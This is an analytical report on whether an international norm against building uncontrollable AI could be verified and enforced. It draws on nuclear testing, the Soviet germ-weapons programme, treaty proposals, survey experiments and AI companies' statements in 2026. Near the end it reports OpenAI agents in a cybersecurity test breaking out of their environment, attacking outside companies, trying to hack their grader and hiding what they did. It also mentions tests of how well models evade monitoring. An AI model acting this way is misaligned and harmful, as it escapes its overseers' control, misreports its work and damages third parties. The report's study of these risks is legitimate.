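An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore produce strong compression waves and relatively weak surface waves, and seismologists compare the two to tell explosions from earthquakes. Some monitoring stations also sample the air for radioactive xenon, which can seep out of the ground. In 2006 a station in northern Canada picked up xenon two weeks after North Korea's first test, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton.

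The treaty's monitoring network has operated provisionally for years. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs it, says the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and that it detected all six North Korean tests. Smaller tests may go undetected. A state can also muffle a larger test by setting off the bomb in a big underground cavity, where the blast compresses air before it reaches the rock. When American engineers tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, with a 380-tonne nuclear explosion, the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. At that rate, a 5,000-tonne test would look like a 70-tonne one, but the state would first have to dig a very large cavity in secret.

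Alleged tests that nobody can confirm are now straining the norm. In February 2026 American officials accused China of secretly testing at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, an assistant secretary of state put the seismic magnitude at 2.75 and suggested that China had muffled the blast. The CTBTO, the monitoring organisation, first said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later it specified that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, that were far too weak for it to identify. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) relied on the CTBTO's first statement in its denial.

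If the treaty were in force, its members could order an inspection at short notice. Without an inspection, the United States can't prove its accusation, and China has no way to clear itself even if it is innocent.

President Trump had already threatened to test in October 2025, when he said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy is the one that tests the weapons, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. The energy secretary said within days that he planned no nuclear explosions, but President Putin still ordered officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests.

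A year later neither country had carried out a full test. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026)). The following week *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported talks about letting each country see the other's sites. This is a fairly healthy response to a suspected breach. But the accusation took more than five years to become public, and a delay that long is acceptable only if the suspected breach does little harm in the meantime.

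### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, forbids developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. It was a written norm against building, but it had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 while it was expanding its own germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said that it employed about 30,000 people at its height, and that one factory in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax within months of an order to mobilise. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that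 grows a vaccine strain.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States said publicly in 1980 that it suspected a breach but could not prove one, and several respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the likely day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

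By then Western governments knew about the programme, because Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, had defected to Britain in October 1989 and described it. They pressed Moscow privately, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end.

Outsiders therefore needed more than 14 years, an accident and a defector to confirm one of the largest treaty breaches ever. The secrecy also harmed Soviet trust in the United States. President Nixon had renounced germ weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks, but many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In the assurance game, a state abstains only if it believes that its rival is abstaining, and the United States could not show that it was.

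A treaty without inspection therefore restrained the Soviet Union less than an informal halt restrained India and Pakistan. Detection was one reason, but Soviet leaders also wanted germ weapons and had the resources to build them in secret, while India had announced its tests in 1998 and had less need for more. The contrast still suggests that campaigners should worry at least as much about whether people can detect a breach as about whether the rule is written.

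### What outsiders can see of an AI project

AI lies between these two cases. The thousands of chips that train a leading model need a building, a power supply and a cooling system, all of which spies and satellite analysts can look for. But a data centre used to train a dangerous model looks the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions, just as a germ-weapons plant looks like a vaccine plant.

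The table gives rough estimates of how large a project would have to be. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training project might achieve 40 percent of that. The table assumes that training lasts 100 days and that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Operations used in training | H100 chips needed | Power | Equivalent in average US homes |
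|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 34,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 3,400 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 340 |

A 40-megawatt site is hard to hide completely, but it would not stand out among the many ordinary data centres of that size. The largest AI sites draw many times as much power, so a company could also hide such a project inside its normal business. A 0.4-megawatt site could fit in an office building. Newer chips need less power for the same work, which lowers all these figures.

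In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. A similar silence about AI research would not attract attention, because the leading companies already keep most of their methods secret, but people might notice if well-known AI researchers suddenly disappeared.

A more basic problem is that detecting a training run doesn't show that anyone has broken the norm. A nuclear explosion is itself the forbidden act, whatever its purpose. By contrast, a training run of 10²⁶ operations might produce a system that people can easily correct, even though a smaller run might produce one they can't. Training runs are also not the only source of danger. A company could have thousands of AI agents design their own successors, and from outside this would look like ordinary use.

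| | Nuclear test | Soviet germ weapons | Training a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can observe | Seismic waves, radioactive gas | Buildings, then an accident and a defector | Chip sales, buildings, power use, staff |
| Innocent explanation | Earthquake or mine blast, for weak signals | Vaccines and medicines | Serving customers |
| Time to confirmation | Usually days, for all but small tests | More than 14 years | Unknown |
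| What confirmation would establish | A breach | A breach | A large model, perhaps a harmless one |

### Better algorithms, smaller projects

Secret AI training is becoming harder to detect. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than additional computing to recent gains in what models can do.

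Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds every year. After about four years it would take 10²⁴, and the project would move from the top row of the first table to the bottom. If algorithms cut the number by nine-tenths every year, this would take two years.

On LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking computing use. Another reader thought it meant that covert projects are easier than people had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. A third, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's claim covered only "most" of the year's models, and that the strongest ones had probably used more computing. Nesov's caution is fair, because secrecy depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities need, and nobody outside the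 companies knows this. But even on Nesov's estimates, the amount needed is falling quickly.

Anthropic has lost some confidence in 10²⁶ FLOPs as a legal threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that this threshold could miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

Researchers have looked for a better measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Companies would promise not to go below a given loss until they could better understand and monitor their systems.

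Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed several drawbacks. The score leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of three successive Claude models that had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone might push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could make their models less safe. Kaplan would rather combine several tests, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much of the company's research AI does by itself. These tests more directly measure the dangers people fear, but only someone inside the company can run them.

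### Checking from the inside

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log everything their chips do and publish what share of that computing goes into making models more capable. In one example, a company that had agreed to slow down would cut that share from 66 to 20 percent and use about half of its chips to serve customers. Making models more capable and serving customers look identical from outside, but the logs would make it possible to tell them apart.

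Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method is not robust enough, because companies would have strong reasons to label research as something else. They think stronger audits could keep the error to around 6 percent even against determined cheating. That would be accurate enough to confirm that an industry has slowed down, but it is less reliable for enforcing a norm that a single project can defeat. If a company had the equivalent of a million H100 chips and could misreport 6 percent of them, it could hide 60,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

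Outside evaluators could also work inside a company, as some now do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an early indication of what they can achieve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but the removals included most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers. METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain.

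So a rival government would have to trust METR on the most important points, and METR was not sure of them itself. Even so, outsiders knew far less about Biopreparat. METR's findings also depend on Anthropic's cooperation, which a company planning a breach would be the least likely to offer.

### The case for a verified treaty

Some researchers conclude from these difficulties that only a treaty with intrusive verification could hold. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. Its main provisions are:

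- **Training limits.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with more than 10²² needs approval and monitoring.
- **Control of chips.** Governments find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and move them to monitored sites. Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else.
- **Research limits.** Members ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and check this partly through interviews and whistleblowers.
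- **Enforcement.** Members restrict chip exports, impose sanctions on states that refuse to cooperate and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

People could keep using existing AI systems. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips, because reliable devices for monitoring them remotely don't exist yet.

The numbers are reasonably consistent. Under the first table's assumptions, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such clusters linked over the internet could do it in about 18 days if the connection didn't slow them down, so governments would have to know where the chips are. The limit on research matters just as much, because without it better algorithms would eventually make 10²⁴ operations enough for a dangerous system.

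Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and might help authoritarian governments. They also acknowledge that new methods of developing AI could make the agreement less effective, and that the political will for it does not exist. They think a halt in one country alone would achieve little, and estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

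Their argument for inspectors is strong if the norm must never fail, because secret projects are hard to detect from outside. But governments that do not yet regard the danger as serious are unlikely to accept inspectors in every large data centre. With nuclear testing, an informal halt came first and collapsed, and the treaty that followed two years later covered only the tests that each side could already detect. An early AI treaty might likewise cover little beyond the largest training runs, which would leave out more and more of the danger as algorithms improved.

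### Sabotage and force

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and escalate to openly attacking power plants or bombing data centres. Since every state would know this, none would gain much by trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that this already roughly describes relations between the major powers, and that governments should make the deterrence more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

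Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known figures, want a treaty backed by force. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that the signatories might have to attack a state that insisted on building superintelligence, and should make this very clear beforehand to prevent miscalculation. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. They concede that a state might take the risk if it believed there was a 95 percent chance of great wealth and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. But they think the real odds are far worse, and that a coalition of major powers could deter even a leader who disagreed.

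Such threats could support a norm, because a state that expects to lose its data centre before it finishes training an AI has less reason to start. The threats might also deter leaders who do not care about disapproval.

However, an attacker needs better information than a critic does, because it has to know where the project is and strike before the system is finished or copied elsewhere. The United States could hit Iran's main nuclear sites partly because inspectors had visited them for years, but in the months afterwards inspectors could not establish what had happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and better hidden programme, most of which was discovered only after the Gulf War ten years later. A project that needs 4 megawatts of power is a much harder target than one that needs a gigawatt, so the threat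 of attack will become less credible as better algorithms reduce the power required.

Threatening sabotage is also much riskier between nuclear powers. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres as safely as the United States bombed Iran, and each might mistake an ordinary expansion of the other's AI industry for a bid for superintelligence. Cyberattacks would be less likely to start a war, but a state could recover from them in weeks or months. Sabotage seems more useful for delaying a breach that spies have already found than as the main deterrent.

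### Leaks and a looser norm

The information that already gets out might be enough for a less demanding norm, such as one that forbids the leading companies to let AI systems develop their successors without human oversight. Its supporters would have to accept that they would miss some breaches. Employees could talk to journalists or regulators, embedded evaluators could report that a company had shut them out, and intelligence agencies could watch for unusual chip purchases.

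Leaks are a deterrent for a company whose staff can leave and speak. If each of 1,000 people who knew about a secret project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it each year, the chance of exposure would be 63 percent within a year and 95 percent within three. The people who knew about the gene-edited twins in China kept quiet, so AI researchers might need legal protection and a clear idea of whom to tell in order to report a secret project.

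The same arithmetic suggests that defectors would rarely expose a project run by a secretive state. If Biopreparat had 20,000 employees on average over 15 years, it produced one important defector in about 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people would produce one about every 300 years. Intelligence agencies might do better, but they can miss activity even at sites they are monitoring. In 1998 India hid its preparations for nuclear tests from American satellites watching the site, partly by working at night, and the CIA learned of the tests from the public announcement.

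A looser norm would therefore bind companies in open societies more tightly than secret government laboratories. This would give governments a reason to distrust it, as Soviet officials distrusted Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons. The norm could still be worth having while the leading systems come from companies with thousands of employees and many customers, because they would struggle to hide a breach and have a lot to lose if caught. It would protect much less once a small team could build an uncontrollable system with a few hundred chips.

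## Surveys on nuclear weapons and on superintelligence

Discovering a breach helps only if people object strongly enough to punish the leaders responsible. Surveys can measure how many people object and what would change their minds. Researchers have studied this in detail for nuclear weapons by asking people whether they would accept a nuclear strike in return for some benefit. Polls on superintelligence are newer and simpler. Most measure whether people want it held back, but not what they would give up to achieve that.

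### Offering people a reason to use the bomb

Ordinary polls suggest that Americans have turned against nuclear attacks. Most approved of the atomic bombing of Japan just after it happened, but by 2015 only 46 percent thought it had been right, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). However, respondents to these polls did not have to choose between the bomb and an invasion that would kill American soldiers.

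In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to choose between conventional and nuclear missiles for a hypothetical attack on a laboratory where Al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb. When both were equally likely to succeed, about one person in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Most opponents seemed to fear setting a precedent that would lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This fear is self-interested, and it could disappear if people came to think the precedent was harmless.

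Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) presented Americans with a modern version of the 1945 choice between invading Japan and dropping the atomic bomb. In July 2015, a representative sample read a made-up news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran and expect to lose about 20,000 of them, or try to end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city.

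The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 55.6 percent preferred the strike to the invasion if the strike would kill 100,000 civilians. If it would kill 2 million, slightly less than half preferred it, but about 60 percent said they would approve of it. Approval is the weaker test because some people will support a president's wartime decision even if they would have decided differently.

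Another version replaced the nuclear strike with conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 percent preferred that to the invasion. Support was therefore about 11 percentage points lower when the strike was nuclear. This difference is a rough measure of the taboo itself, separate from objections to killing civilians, and it is fairly small.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a larger version of the Iran experiment, with 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. Each read one of 14 versions of a story, which varied the number of American soldiers who would die without a nuclear strike. When the story mentioned no military deaths, 13.8 percent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. That share rose to 50 percent when the strike would save 40,000 soldiers. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent.

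More than 20 percent of respondents chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers, and about as many did so when it would kill 2 million Iranians as when it would kill 100,000. Psychologists call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Campaigners against uncontrollable AI might therefore gain less than they expect by saying it could kill billions rather than millions.

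Support for a nuclear attack also depended on the options people were given. Among people who had considered only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent chose it. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support rose to 40 percent. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Similarly, a company could make a dangerous AI project look moderate by comparing it with a rival's more reckless one.

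Personality made a large difference too. People with the most punitive views on subjects such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those with the least punitive views. Overall, Republicans supported nuclear use much more than Democrats did, but highly punitive people in the two parties hardly differed in their support. If leaders vary as much as voters do, restraint depends partly on who is in office.

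### When the aversion is stronger

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tried to measure how averse people are to each type of weapon. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 Americans ten pairs of possible attacks on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a war with Japan. The weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths varied at random, so the researchers could separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of its effects.

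The expected number of deaths mattered most, but people also preferred some weapons to others. Cyberattacks ranked first, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. When a nuclear attack had a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear one had 65 percent, 76 percent of people chose the non-nuclear attack. This is good evidence that the aversion to nuclear weapons is more than a calculation about results.

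But this aversion may not be specific to nuclear weapons. People disliked chemical and biological weapons almost as much, and Allison and colleagues note that an earlier survey found chemical weapons less acceptable than nuclear ones.

| Study | What the nuclear strike offered | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| *Atomic Aversion* | No better chance of success | About 20% |
| *Atomic Aversion* | Twice the chance of success | About 50% |
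| Sagan and Valentino | 20,000 soldiers saved, 100,000 civilians killed | 55.6% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | No soldiers mentioned, 100,000 civilians killed | 13.8% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | 40,000 soldiers saved, 100,000 civilians killed | 50% |
| Allison and colleagues | A 95% chance of success instead of 65% | 24% |

The low figure in the last row has at least two possible explanations. First, China and Russia, unlike Iran and al-Qaeda, could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Allison and colleagues note that support for nuclear use is generally higher against opponents without them. Second, their participants also saw several non-nuclear ways to attack the same target. Such alternatives probably reduce support for nuclear use, whereas a second, more terrible nuclear option increases it. Controllable AI might reduce support for uncontrollable systems in the same way.

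### Other countries

Americans are not unusual in their willingness to support nuclear use. In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino compared them with people in Britain, France and Israel. In all four countries, a majority or nearly a majority would support using nuclear weapons when they worked better than conventional ones, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. Israelis supported nuclear use most and the British least, while the French and Americans were about equal.

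The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* describes four experiments in the United States and India. People were as willing to support a nuclear attack by an ally as one by their own government, but less willing to support one by a country that was not a friend. According to Lawfare, 37 to 54 percent supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. None of the targets had nuclear weapons.

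This is a bad sign for a norm, because a norm requires people to condemn an act no matter who commits it. Americans who would be outraged by a Chinese attempt to build uncontrollable AI might excuse an American one.

Real nuclear threats do not seem to have weakened the aversion, at least in Russia. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* reports that Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO countries stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine.

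People can also hold views that seem to conflict. Rodriguez and Herzog, with several colleagues, surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries in June 2023. In every country, most people supported at least one policy in favour of nuclear weapons, such as retaliating with them, and at least one against them, such as a treaty banning them. Someone may want a world without nuclear weapons and still want their own country protected by them while others have them. Majority support for banning a technology therefore does not mean that people would want their own country to stop first.

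### Do these answers predict what leaders would do?

Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to seriously constrain a president thinking about using nuclear weapons in a war. They also argued that their experiment, if anything, understated support for using them, because a news story cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945.

Critics doubt that the answers mean so much. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are "stripped of real political stakes and context". Their own experiment, run before the 2016 presidential election, used real statements by Donald Trump about nuclear weapons. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that ethical and legal norms against targeting civilians significantly constrained American opinion, especially when the survey prompted people to think about them. In a real crisis, churches, allies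 and opposition politicians would probably prompt people to do so. Sagan and Valentino still found the levels of support "deeply troubling", as they wrote in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and called for research on how to reduce them.

The Iran scenario also makes a nuclear strike look unusually useful. In the 2024 version, participants learned that a strike would reduce American deaths to zero, which no general could honestly promise. Support was lower when the strike would cut expected deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it would cut them from 8,000 to zero, although both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers. The Vietnam War killed about 58,000 Americans, nearly three times as many as the 2015 scenario threatened, and no president used nuclear weapons to end it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that much of the public would tolerate a nuclear strike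 if its leaders presented it as a way to save soldiers, but weak evidence that leaders would order one.

Researchers know less about the views of the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe* (2021) compares 2,020 citizens with 101 members of the German parliament and reports an aversion to using the weapons and doubts about their military value. But Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied American war games from the Cold War and found that participating officials worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. Their decisions were also hypothetical, although the players knew much more than the average citizen.

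Leaders do pay some attention to public opinion. Allison and colleagues cite research finding that seeing poll results changed politicians' views on international issues, and that public resistance made military officers more cautious about recommending force. Archives show that Eisenhower and Nixon also held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they expected outrage. Neither had a survey experiment to consult, so they relied on their own estimates of how people would react. A shallow public aversion can therefore restrain a leader who believes it is deep. This restraint is fragile, because an adviser could produce a poll showing that most voters would accept the act.

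### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested language models instead of people. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in a series of 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

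Payne found that the taboo was no obstacle to nuclear escalation. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever backed down, though some reduced the level of violence. Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a time limit but won 75 percent of those with one.

Payne's results are not evidence about human leaders, because the models had no citizens to protect and no career or life to lose, and the game rewarded winning. Payne mentions an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts given the same crisis between the United States and China. He thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers first check them against how people reason. His results matter mainly for governments that take advice from AI, since a model might recommend an option that human advisers would be ashamed to propose.

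### What polls on superintelligence ask

The best-known finding comes from a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this finding. The institute campaigns for exactly such a restriction, which is a reason to look closely at the poll question, though it does not make the figure wrong.

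The 64 percent includes people who would accept superintelligence once someone had proved it safe and people who never want it. The two groups would disagree as soon as a company claimed to have that proof. The safety condition also makes it easy to agree, since few people would say they want a dangerous technology before it is safe. The question also leaves out the downsides of waiting, such as delayed medical treatments or a Chinese lead.

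Other polls have found similar views. According to Roussel and colleagues, 43 percent of people in a 2023 YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60 percent supported a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. In a January 2025 YouGov poll commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, 60 percent of British respondents favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans.

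In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is stronger evidence of support than agreement with a question that mentions no drawback. But "more slowly" is vague, and keeping rules is a much smaller step than giving up superintelligence.

Chinese opinion matters just as much for a norm, but the available evidence is less direct. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese participants thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. This suggests that campaigners cannot assume the American figures apply in China. It does not show that Chinese people would reject the norm, because someone can like today's AI products and still fear a system that nobody can control. All these polls predate the AI advances and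 incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinion in either country.

People who oppose something in a poll may not care enough to act on it. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned AI. A politician who ignored the 64 percent would probably have lost few votes. No leading developer paused in response to the 2023 majority for a pause.

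### An experiment that would offer a gain

Nobody knows whether opposition to superintelligence would weaken as much as opposition to nuclear strikes does when researchers offer people something in return. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, are closer to superintelligence than nuclear weapons are. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people often oppose them in ordinary polls, but American experiments suggest that support depends on the context. Those experiments frequently asked about terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval.

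Opposition to uncontrollable AI could be firmer than opposition to nuclear strikes, because killing foreigners in the Iran scenario would protect American soldiers, whereas an uncontrollable system would endanger its builders and their families. But the Iranian deaths in the scenario are nearly certain, while an AI disaster is only a possibility, which makes it easier to dismiss when the reward is large.

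Researchers could test this by adapting the Iran experiment. Participants would read a news story about a company that wants to train a system its own engineers might be unable to control, and they would say whether the government should allow it. The researchers would vary three things at random:

- **The gain.** The story would mention no benefit, or say that the system's medical discoveries would save 1,000, 20,000 or 1 million American lives a year.
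- **The risk.** Experts would put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 1, 10 or 30 percent.
- **The rival.** China would either have verifiably stopped similar work or be about to finish it.

This makes 24 versions. With 200 people reading each, about as many as in the 2024 study, the experiment would need 4,800 participants. At each level of gain, 1,200 people would respond, giving a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a much weaker effect than the one for nuclear weapons.

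If support for building rose steadily with the promised gain, most of the opposition in today's polls would come from weighing risks against benefits, and a large enough promised gain could reverse it. If a large group refused at every level, that group would be the best available measure of a taboo. A follow-up question could add a more reckless project to test whether participants then found the first one acceptable. Participants should also say whether they would vote against a politician who allowed the project or refuse to work for the company, since a norm needs people who will punish violators. Half of the participants could read about a Chinese company instead of an American one, to show whether people apply the same standard to both.

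The researchers would need to repeat the experiment in China and, if possible, with the officials and executives who would make the decision. Few of them would take part. With 101 participants, the number of members of parliament in the German study, the researchers could compare only two versions of the story, with about 50 people each, and could reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 percentage points.

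## What AI companies and researchers have said and done

The executives who would decide whether to build an uncontrollable system are unlikely to take part in a survey experiment, but anyone can compare their public promises with what their companies do. Scientists and campaigners have acted as norm entrepreneurs on AI since at least 2023, and the heads of several leading companies joined them in 2026. Unlike Henry Dunant, who persuaded armies to spare the wounded but had no army of his own, these executives are asking for restraint in a race that their own companies are running.

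### The open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No leading developer paused. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the dangers of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

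In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and another was that none should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. The other three concerned weapons, deception and the pursuit of power. The agreement resembles Schelling's exercise of asking people in two rival countries to write down the same limit, although the scientists could talk to each other and Schelling's players could not. The scientists also did not speak for their governments.

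In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They let governments choose the lines, which made the call easy to sign but gave rivals nothing specific to converge on. The Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, was more specific and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. No head of a leading AI company signed it.

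### The turn of September 2026

Anthropic was the first to change its language, saying in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI (the most advanced models). Philstar (2026) reported that Anthropic's conditions would require several major companies, especially in the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

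In July Amodei and many employees of rival companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wanted tools for slowing down together, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. According to The Decoder, the statement did not call for a stop or a pause. Some signatories wanted more than that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

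By then OpenAI had lost control of some of its own AI agents. During a cybersecurity test, the agents broke out of their closed environment and attacked outside companies to get a better score. One of those companies was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Amodei, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group tried to hack the program that was grading it. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* adds that the agents hid what they were doing.

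Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, so this was not uncontrollable AI as defined here. But a limited failure like this might help a norm form, as radioactive fallout helped the movement against nuclear weapons. Amodei used it that way, warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

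On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but defended the company as trying its best. His position is consistent with the game models, in which even a worried player builds if it expects its rivals to build anyway.

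Amodei published his essay four days later, at 10 a.m. on a Saturday. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

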